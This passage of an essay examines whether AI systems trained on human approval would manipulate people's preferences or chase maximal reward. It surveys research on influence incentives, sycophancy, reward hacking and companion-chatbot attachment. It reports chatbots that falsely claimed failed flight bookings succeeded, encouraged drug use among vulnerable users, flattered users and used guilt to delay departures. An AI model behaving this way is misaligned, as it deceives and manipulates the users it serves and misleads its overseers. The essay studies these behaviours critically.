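|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary pleasure | Stimulate the brain's pleasure circuits | Pleasure no longer depends on events | The brain adapts, or pleasure requires change |
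| Reward prediction error | Lower the person's expectations | Ordinary events become pleasant surprises | Expecting less is itself a disappointment |
| Preference fulfilment | Make the person want easier things | The world already matches the new wants | The person resists, or the old wants return |
| Expressed approval | Flatter the person | The person approves before seeing the consequences | The person notices the flattery |

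If happiness depends on beating a reference point, as in Rayo and Becker's model, an AI can raise it by lowering the reference point. If the AI lowered the forager's reference point from 100 pieces of fruit to 80 while she still gathered about 100, her chance of a happy day would rise from 50% to about 98%. But she would soon learn to expect 100 again, so the AI would have to keep intervening. The user whose expectations rise by half of each prediction error would expect 2.5 more after an error of +5, so the AI would have to lower her expectations by 2.5 each day to produce that error every evening.

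It would also have to do this without disappointing her. If it lowered her expectations by giving her a run of bad evenings, the negative errors would cancel the later gains. Warning her to expect a bad week wouldn't work either, because Daswani and Leike's full definition of happiness counts bad news about the future as a loss. The AI would need a method that the definition doesn't count as a loss, such as making her forget how good last week was.

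Giving a person wants that are easier to satisfy can look much more benign. Carroll's team describes a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant that maximised her future satisfaction might find that soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging her to eat well. She would then eat badly and be truly satisfied. Her earlier self might be horrified by this outcome, but the objective gives that opinion no weight.

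Flattery needs the least power of the four, because a model can do it with words alone. People rate a chatbot's answer after reading it, so the answer can raise its rating by swaying them as well as by being good. Carroll's team suggests that training on such ratings may encourage a model to win over its raters with flattery, an air of authority or the omission of inconvenient information.

### Whose evaluation should count?

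An obvious response to Bob's case is to stop letting the converted Bob score his own conversion. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight objectives that differ mainly in whose evaluation counts. It tests them on Bob and several other imaginary people, including Derek, whom the paper adapts from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI could motivate him to become a poet, and he would then hate being one.

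The table shows what an AI with each objective would do if Bob started as his ordinary self and Derek started with his ambition.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
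| Natural shifts | The one the person would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI may not alter how it develops | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
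| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward gives the AI the most freedom to change people. The AI would convert Bob even with a horizon of one step, because Bob is already a believer when he judges the conversion and scores it at 100. It stops encouraging Derek at the last step so that he goes back to longing for poetry and approves of the time he spent on it.

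Initial reward is close to Hibbard's 2014 proposal to judge possible futures by people's present values. It protects ordinary Bob, but if Bob is already a believer when the AI learns his values, the AI will keep him a believer and convert him again if he has doubts. Carroll's team calls this reward lock-in. Hibbard wanted the AI to relearn people's values regularly, but this may not help, since a locked-in Bob would say he wanted to stay as he was. More surprisingly, an AI that serves Derek's initial ambition changes him into someone who no longer has it, and then keeps him writing poetry he hates.

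The natural-shifts objective accounts for the ways a person would have changed anyway. However, it doesn't reward helping someone develop better values than they would have reached alone. An AI following it would also still push Derek into poetry, because without the AI he would have kept his ambition. A privileged reward works well if the designers choose the right evaluation. One candidate is what the person would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, but nobody is in that position, so somebody has to decide what it would involve.

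The two objectives that leave both men alone do so by making the AI very cautious. Constrained real-time reward forbids any change to how the person's evaluations develop, and in most of the paper's examples an AI that obeys this rule must do nothing. *Constructive Alignment* proposes a less strict rule that would limit the size and speed of such changes.

ParetoUD permits a policy only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as doing nothing. If several policies pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. The AI can still help Taylor, another of the paper's characters, who can't decide whether to be a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all consider staying undecided the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. But a single version's objection blocks a change, and for Bob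 and Derek the only policy that passes is doing nothing.

Perhaps no formula based only on the scores can do better. Suppose Diana is tired and on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Energised Diana scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. These scores are the same as Bob's, so a formula that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike. Someone who thinks that the trainer should nudge Diana, but that the AI shouldn't convert Bob, needs a reason other than the scores.

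### A change that nobody wants

Real-time reward has another problem, similar to the bliss loop. Suppose a person's ordinary self scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while their altered self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone. But the altered self gives much higher scores to both options, and the person stays altered only while the AI keeps influencing them, so over time the AI gets more reward by continuing to influence them.

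Leaving the person alone for ten steps earns a total reward of 50. Influencing them for nine steps and stopping at the tenth earns 0 at the first step, 20 at each of the next eight and 25 at the last, for a total of 185. An AI that maximises real-time reward will therefore alter the person against the wishes of both their original and altered selves.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the scores mean. If they are amounts of pleasure on a single scale, a hedonist could say that 20 is better than 5, whatever the person prefers. Carroll's team replies that the objective assumes we can compare and add scores from different selves, and that an AI should respect what all of a person's selves agree on. The reply is strongest when the scores are ratings, because a person who gives everything 20 more points may be happier or may just be using the scale differently.

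A defender of real-time reward could argue that Bob's scores are wrong. If conversion would ruin the rest of his life, ordinary Bob should score it far below −100. But if ordinary Bob can lower his score to prevent conversion, converted Bob can raise his to preserve it, and neither has a reason to stop.

### Why a short horizon is no cure

An AI that looked only one or two steps ahead would leave ordinary Bob alone, so designers might try to keep their systems short-sighted. This prevents influence that takes a long time to work or to produce a benefit, but it also makes the AI ignore harms that take a long time to appear. For example, a misleading headline gets a click now but makes disappointed readers trust the site less later. A recommender that looks one step ahead will choose the headline, while one that looks further ahead may learn to avoid it. Carroll's team says that avoiding clickbait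 was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. However, a longer horizon could also let a recommender discover how to make its users addicted.

Training for language models has mostly been short-sighted. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that existing methods account for people's immediate preferences but not for how those preferences may deteriorate over time. *Position*, a 2026 paper on language models and well-being, argues that ratings from single sessions favour answers that agree with users and validate their perspective, even when disagreement would be better for them. Flattery is easy to produce and works immediately, so the AI doesn't need to plan ahead to benefit from it.

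*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that uses short-sightedness well but doesn't remove this problem. The system optimises one step at a time, and an overseer judges how useful each step is likely to be later. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, but the new method did not. The researchers prove that their method removes the incentive to control later rewards. The system still has an incentive to sway the overseer's judgement of the current step, and the researchers say the method can't solve sycophancy.

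Lengthening the horizon doesn't solve it either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training a language model on whole conversations with a simulated user, using the average score of its replies as the reward. The scoring model was still easy to exploit, and the language model did so in some of the same ways as in single-reply training, such as asking several questions at once.

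A longer relationship also makes slower kinds of influence worthwhile. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, considers an AI that can only give advice and earns approval for each answer. The user's reliance, ε, is the share of decisions in which she simply does what the AI suggests. Her approval is q + αε, where q is her approval of the answer itself and αε is the extra approval she gives because she second-guesses the AI less. In each round, the AI can give its most helpful answer or a slightly worse one that makes her more reliant. The worse answer lowers her approval by c now but closes a fraction η of the gap between her current reliance and complete reliance.

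If reliance doesn't fade on its own, the AI benefits from building it only when the discount factor γ is greater than c/(αη + c). Oberman sets α at 1, c at 0.1 and η at 0.01, which gives a threshold of about 0.91. With γ at 0.95 and sessions that start from zero reliance, the best policy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16. If the relationship never ended, the AI would build reliance for about 64 rounds, until the user followed its advice in 47% of her decisions, and then give only its most helpful answers. This would leave her goals unchanged but give her less control over her own life.

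It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. In 2016 YouTube chose videos one step at a time, but based each choice on how long it expected the user to keep watching in that session. Carroll's team shows that, under idealised conditions, repeatedly retraining such a system on its own results would lead to the same policy as planning the whole session in advance.

### Why behaviour can't show that an AI has overridden someone

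The model assumes that the AI knows how each version of a person would evaluate every action. A real system would have to infer this, usually from what people do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove that behaviour alone is not enough to infer it.

We can describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only π = p(R), her behaviour in every situation. For any R, some planner produces exactly that behaviour. Suppose a woman uses a brain stimulator all day. She may want to do so and be perfectly rational, want the opposite and be perfectly bad at getting what she wants, or want nothing in particular and behave like this regardless. An observer cannot rule out any of these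 explanations by watching her, however long they watch.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the woman's behaviour, as scientists often do, doesn't help identify what she wants. The three explanations of her behaviour are about as simple as any could be, because each adds almost nothing to a description of what she does. A realistic explanation has to include her particular biases, which are complicated. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for chocolate more than how much they would pay for wine. Reversing both a person's wants and her planner also leaves her behaviour unchanged and adds hardly any complexity, so we can't even use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from the opposite.

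The same problem arises if an AI drugs someone so that she pursues a new goal. She may now want the new goal and be pursuing it rationally, or the drug may be making her act against what she has always wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third possibility, that the drug has destroyed her ability to act on her wants but happens to make her pursue what she now wants. All three explanations fit her behaviour equally well. Most people would say that the drug has overridden her wants, based on their beliefs about drugs and people.

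An AI that isn't sure what a person wants could gain by exploiting that uncertainty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that her original wants are hard to satisfy and the AI can score only 0.7 on them. It could instead make her pursue an easy goal, which would score 1 if she really wants that goal in her altered state and 0.69 if she still has her original wants. Even if the AI thinks the first possibility has only a 5% chance, altering her has an expected score of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.69 = 0.7055, slightly more than the 0.7 from leaving her alone.

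Looking at how a person reaches her decisions might provide better evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a strong hand and calls her opponent's confident bet. She may make the same call because she wants his money and is judging by the cards, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and is judging by his confidence. If she were a computer program, one could read the code to find out which, provided the names in it meant what they seemed to mean. Nobody yet knows how to read a human brain in this way.

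Otherwise, an AI needs some assumption about what people want or how they go wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for instance, considers people who are still learning what they like, such as viewers finding out which films they enjoy. Such an assumption could make the problem solvable, but if it is mistaken, the AI could treat damage as progress.

### From incentive to behaviour

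An influence incentive matters little in practice if the AI can't influence people, or can do so only at a large loss. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about systems that learn from human feedback. If the user in the earlier illustration lost 500 points in the implant's first week instead of 20, the implant would take until week 103 to overtake service worth 5 points a week. Talking to people is much easier than operating on them, so the incentive to persuade or flatter them is likely to matter long before any incentive to perform surgery.

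The incentive also depends on what counts as doing nothing. A news feed has to show its users something, and any default will affect them. Carroll's team treats ordinary news as the default in its clickbait example, but admits that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

A system may also fail to learn that influencing the person would increase its reward. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention limited data, too little training and limited capacity as possible reasons, and add that training can get stuck on a policy that is good but not the best. This could happen in Bob's case, where the AI can choose among eight sequences of actions over three steps. Exposing him to conspiracy theories at every step gives a total reward of 100, and leaving him alone throughout gives 30. The other six sequences all give less than 30, so a system that learned by trial and error could easily conclude that showing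 him conspiracy theories is always worse than leaving him alone.

Flattery doesn't have this barrier because it works immediately. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that training on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings produced manipulative language models.

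## Do AI systems trained on people's approval already take shortcuts?

AI systems trained on people's approval already take shortcuts, though so far only with words. They flatter users, hide bad news from them and, in one case, keep saying goodbye. The best-known shortcut is sycophancy, which means giving answers that please the user instead of ones that are accurate or in the user's interests.

### What did chatbots learn from thumbs and hearts?

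In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and four colleagues trained language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. They used simulated users because a similar experiment on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. As they describe in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they started with a small model that already behaved safely in almost every situation they tried. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model produced the users' ratings. The researchers then trained the first model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

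In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that it had made the booking, or to ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and it learned to encourage them.

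The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice. Background notes described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the model also learned to target them when the notes gave other clues. It scored the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer who looked only at averages would have missed the problem.

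Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data did little to stop the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but the booking chatbot then talked users out of booking instead of lying about the flight.

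When the researchers let a model trained in the therapy setting reason privately before it answered, it nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. It isn't clear whether this reasoning caused the advice, because a model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produces its answer.

These results show what training can do when some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would. They also don't settle whether a longer horizon makes manipulation worse. The researchers found no significant increase in harm when they extended conversations from one or two steps to as many as ten, but training at that length was unstable.

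OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users after it updated GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of users and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

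Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. A small group of users tried the new model first and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave more weight to the users' response. A model that has learned to please people will do well on a test of whether people like it, so the user trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy.

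OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on the Monday. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A longer horizon could also reward slower kinds of influence.

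OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't say how much of the change came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more informative experiment, in which Meta trained its chatbot on "love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to messages. Users give hearts to about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

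They first trained a model on a million past messages to predict whether a message would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, with reward weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for predicted hearts. They randomly assigned real users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
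|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The extra goodbyes arose because people often give a heart as they leave a conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts learned to end conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time.

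The goodbyes probably explain only a small part of the gain in hearts. If the new ones were also twice as likely as average to get a heart, an extra 2.1% of messages containing "bye" would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain must have come from something else. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and some users may well have enjoyed these conversations more. But the model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

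Han and colleagues dealt with this by limiting the weight on hearts, and preferred the version with a weight of 0.1. That version didn't say goodbye repeatedly, but its share of messages containing "bye" still nearly tripled. They also suggested rewarding hearts only when an answer scores well on helpfulness, but left this for later work. Of these three cases, theirs is the best evidence that real users' approval can teach a chatbot a shortcut, because the versions differed only in how much hearts counted.

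### How much sycophancy comes from approval?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, late 2026) suggests that chatbots are sycophantic only partly because people reward them for it. The paper examines three collections of human judgements that developers can use for training. In one, from a website where people compare two models' answers, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%. In the remaining 52%, the two answers were equally agreeable.

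Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic, so the cases where the user is wrong matter more. When users of the website made unsound moral claims, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23 percentage points. In another collection, from a project that recruited people in five countries to study their different values, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won. Whether approval favours flattery therefore depends largely on who gives it and what they think they are judging.

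Much of a model's sycophancy can also appear before it is trained on people's approval. A language model usually learns to predict text first, then to imitate example answers, and then to produce answers people prefer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage in three small open models, with three tests. After the imitation stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. That last stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

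Different kinds of sycophancy may have different origins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Even the versions that had only learned to predict text moved towards a wrong answer when the question came with a claim that this answer was right, and they moved further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. But these versions largely kept their answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than the version it came from. The later stages therefore seem to teach models to back down, though those stages include imitation as well as training on preferences.

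Sycophancy alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to exploit approval, because the model may have picked up the habit from human writing or from the example answers. However, the models that Yang and colleagues studied learned from fixed collections of preferred and rejected answers, whereas Meta's chatbot kept producing new answers and its training reinforced those with the best predicted chance of a heart. Training of this kind gives a model more opportunity to discover a shortcut.

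Sycophancy persists, but its frequency varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages from fictional users, each containing a claim that a good answer might need to correct or qualify. The share of answers with inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 48% for the worst. Models agreed inappropriately most often with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, 34% of the time on average, compared with 14% for the most open-minded users.

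The researchers then put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, much as an assistant with memory might. This increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 21 points for GPT-4o Mini, an older model, but only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of someone else made little difference. The users were fictional, though, and newer models have since replaced even the most recent of the 14.

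Developers can reduce sycophancy, but a less agreeable model isn't always a better one. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that when a user objects to an answer, a model trained to stand firm may ignore good reasons to change its mind.

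### What happens to people who talk to a friendlier AI for a month?

Developers can measure approval immediately, but the effects on people may take weeks to appear. The most detailed evidence comes from two trials with 3,534 British adults. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports how they responded to a chatbot that seeks a relationship with its user. This kind of chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, shares more about itself over time and shows an interest in the user as a friend would.

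The researchers controlled this behaviour by changing the model's internal activity. They trained a vector v, a list of numbers that represents a direction in that activity. Adding v at one layer of the network made relationship-seeking answers more likely, and subtracting it made cold, formal answers more likely. If h is the layer's normal activity, the altered activity is

h + λv,

where λ sets the strength of the effect. The trials used five settings of λ: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users could have overridden it by asking the chatbot to act differently.

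In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had one session with the chatbot and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

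After each conversation in the main trial, people rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher for engagement than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while those of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. If both trends continued at the same rate, the gap would close after about another 12 sessions, but nobody tested this.

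This looks like hedonic adaptation in both directions, since people got used to the warmth and also grew to like the chatbot that lacked it. Ratings of helpfulness didn't differ between the friendly and cold versions at any point in the month. A developer who collected ratings only after a first conversation would have seen an engagement advantage nearly three times as large as the one that remained after four weeks, and would have had no sign that the friendlier chatbot was no more useful.

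Even as the friendly versions lost their appeal, people became more attached to the chatbot. At the end of each week, the researchers measured what they call separation distress by asking how far people agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. It was 6 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the friendlier ones. But people felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on, and this decline was also faster with the friendlier versions.

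Most of the increase in distress came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot. They may not have noticed until then that they had become attached to it. Some may also have been sorry that a paid study they enjoyed was ending, but that wouldn't explain why distress was higher with the friendlier versions.

The researchers also tested attachment at the end of the study by telling people that the servers would shut down and letting them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra money, but 44% did it. The odds were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials. Overall, the friendly versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold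 ones.

The chatbot also changed what people later wanted. After a month with a relationship-seeking version, people rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship about 6 points higher than people who had used a relationship-avoiding one. A single session had no detectable effect a month later. Both groups started with similar preferences, so this is a small example of an AI system changing the preferences people will use to judge later systems. The researchers set how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, rather than leaving this to an optimiser, but training a system to bring people back would tend to reward relationship-seeking behaviour.

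### How many people came to want it more and like it less?

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results as a separation of wanting from liking, as in addiction research. They measured wanting by separation distress, and liking by ratings of engagement and likeability. For each person in the main trial, they estimated whether each measure rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting went up | Wanting went down |
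|---|---|---|
| Liking went up | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking went down | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% whose wanting increased while their liking decreased fit the pattern of a developing dependency, but they didn't have to show any sign of compulsive use to be counted. The figure covers everyone in the main trial, including those who talked to the coldest chatbot. Being sad that conversations have ended also isn't quite the same as wanting more of them. And because the figure depends only on the direction of each change, a person whose liking fell by a fraction of a point counts the same as someone who came to dislike the chatbot.

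The difference between versions is more informative. Kirk's team estimates that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show the dependency pattern, which corresponds to roughly 25% of people compared with 21%. The estimate rises to one more in every 11 when people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking version are compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. These differences are modest for one person, but companion apps have hundreds of millions of users.

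Relationship-seeking had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health. If they had become happier or less lonely, their attachment might have been a good thing. The researchers scored both kinds of health from measures of depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being, taken before and after the month. For emotional health, the estimated difference between the friendly and cold versions was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. That rules out all but very small average effects in either direction over four weeks, but not larger effects on a few vulnerable people or over several years.

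People did feel better immediately after talking to a friendly version, by about 2.5 points more than after talking to a cold one, but this benefit also faded over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the personal conversations probably did no harm. They might just have benefited more from using the time for something else, such as discussing politics.

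### Is a friendlier AI always more appealing?

Engagement peaked with the moderately relationship-seeking chatbot (λ = 0.5) and fell with the most relationship-seeking one (λ = 1). People's attachment, their tendency to see the AI as a friend and their interest in future AI companionship followed the same pattern. Kirk's team compares this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel when a robot looks almost human. A chatbot that gushes, or claims to have had a childhood, may put people off in a similar way.

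This counts against the simple view that an AI raises satisfaction by giving people ever more of something they like. A rat will often press harder for a stronger current, but people in the trial responded less well when friendliness was increased further. The result is much weaker evidence against the idea that an AI would optimise people's approval, because an optimiser that could adjust λ would stop at the setting with the best ratings. In this trial, that was also roughly where people became most attached.

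Developers may already be close to that setting. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10, and found that scores rose by an average of almost one point a year. The typical 2025 model behaved like their chatbot with λ at about 0.28. They suggest that training on short-term preferences may explain the trend, but they didn't test this, and developers may also have made their models friendlier on purpose. As the chatbot became friendlier, it also became more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, although the main trials used neither extreme.

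### What happens when people use chatbots heavily, or try to leave?

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran another four-week trial, with 981 people (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and varied whether the conversations were personal. These differences had little consistent effect. But people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot tended to end the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

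Heavy use may have caused these problems, or people who were already becoming lonely may have used the chatbot more. Kirk's team avoided this difficulty by randomising the chatbot's behaviour and giving everyone roughly the same amount of conversation, but that means their trial can't show what happens when people talk to a friendly AI for hours a day. Neither trial found that a warmer or more engaging chatbot clearly improved people's social lives or mental health.

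In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner. In more than a third of cases, the app replied with a tactic that could delay the user's departure, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with American adults, some of these tactics led people to write up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye.

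De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did. An app that measured satisfaction by time spent would have counted an irritated user's protests as a success. The same tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that looked only at conversation length could lose customers by increasing it.

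Meta's chatbot learned to hurry people out of conversations because they often gave hearts as they left, whereas the companion apps tried to keep them from leaving. Hearts and minutes spent chatting are both plausible signs that someone likes a chatbot, but they reward opposite responses to the end of a conversation, and neither shows whether it was a good time for the person to stop. De Freitas and colleagues didn't study how the apps were built, so the apps' tactics might have come from training on engagement or from the developers' instructions.

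### How close is any of this to a maximal reward state?

No system in these studies brought anyone near a lasting maximum of satisfaction. Users gave hearts to about 0.13% of messages from even the version of Meta's chatbot that received the most. In the main trial by Kirk's team, scores for separation distress, reliance on the chatbot and feeling understood each averaged between 40 and 50 out of 100, and the friendly versions became less engaging over time. People who become seriously dependent on a chatbot may be even further from lasting pleasure. Yang and colleagues mention cases in which people linked sycophantic chatbots to delusions and suicide.

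The simulated users in the 2024 experiments came closest to expressing maximum approval, because the researchers kept training until the ratings stopped rising. But those users were language models told what to like. Real people can get bored, notice flattery or close the app, and few of them ever press the heart button.

The chatbots could also influence people only through words. They couldn't set a person's expectations directly or act on her brain. Their shortcuts were ones that training could find by trial and error, as Turner's account of reward would predict. There is strong evidence that approval is a poor proxy for people's interests, and some evidence that people can keep wanting a chatbot after they stop liking it. But nobody has tested systems with better tools, so we don't know whether they would seek a maximal reward state.

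## Would people choose a life of maximal pleasure?

Most people say they would turn down a life of guaranteed pleasure if it meant leaving the real world. Philosophers long treated this refusal as close to proof that pleasure isn't the only thing good for a person. Surveys since 2010 have weakened that argument by showing that people's answers depend heavily on the details of the offer. Surveys also can't show whether someone who refuses constant pleasure today would be glad of it once she had it.

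### Nozick's experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she wanted. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which she has to decide whether to enter for the rest of her life and won't remember deciding. Everyone else can have a machine too, so she doesn't need to stay outside to help them.

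Nozick's target was hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how well a life goes for the person living it. If hedonism is true and the machine offers more pleasure than ordinary life, people should plug in. Nozick thought most wouldn't, and the University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine* sets out his reasons. People want to do things as well as experience doing them. Someone who solves a puzzle in a dream is disappointed to wake up and find it unsolved. People also want to be a certain kind of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor kind, only what Nozick calls an "indeterminate blob". Finally, the machine confines its user to a world that other people have designed, with no contact with any deeper reality.

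Nozick then imagined two more machines. One would turn a user into whatever kind of person she wanted to be, and the other would produce in the real world the results her imagined actions would have had. She could become a brilliant doctor, have a machine produce a cure for the common cold, and then enjoy the experience of discovering it. If something is still missing, it seems to be that she didn't discover the cure herself.

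### Pleasure without a simulated life

A maximal reward state needn't simulate a life. An AI that maximised momentary pleasure would have no reason to make its user believe she was writing a novel if it could stimulate the pleasure circuits in her brain directly. This weakens the objection that Nozick's experience machine deceives its user, because she could know exactly what the device was doing and still enjoy it. But his point that people want to do things, and not just have the experience of doing them, applies with more force, since she wouldn't even seem to be doing anything.

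In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Inglis (2021) asked people about a similar case, in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that gives a constant, heroin-like high without any virtual reality. Only 5.3% of participants, at a Chinese university, called this a good future that we should try to bring about. The result may be weaker evidence about individual well-being than it seems, because a question about everybody's future invites moral judgement. Some participants may also have imagined that the high would become boring, although the description ruled that out.

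People are much more willing to accept pleasure if they can carry on with their lives. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that 29% of participants favoured pleasure when it came from a machine and 53% when it came from a pill. The pill changes how a person feels but not what she perceives, so she can still go to work and see her friends. An assistant that quietly adjusted its user's mood would be more like the pill than the machine. Pills are also more familiar than brain machines, which may account for some of the difference.

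### What if you were already in the machine?

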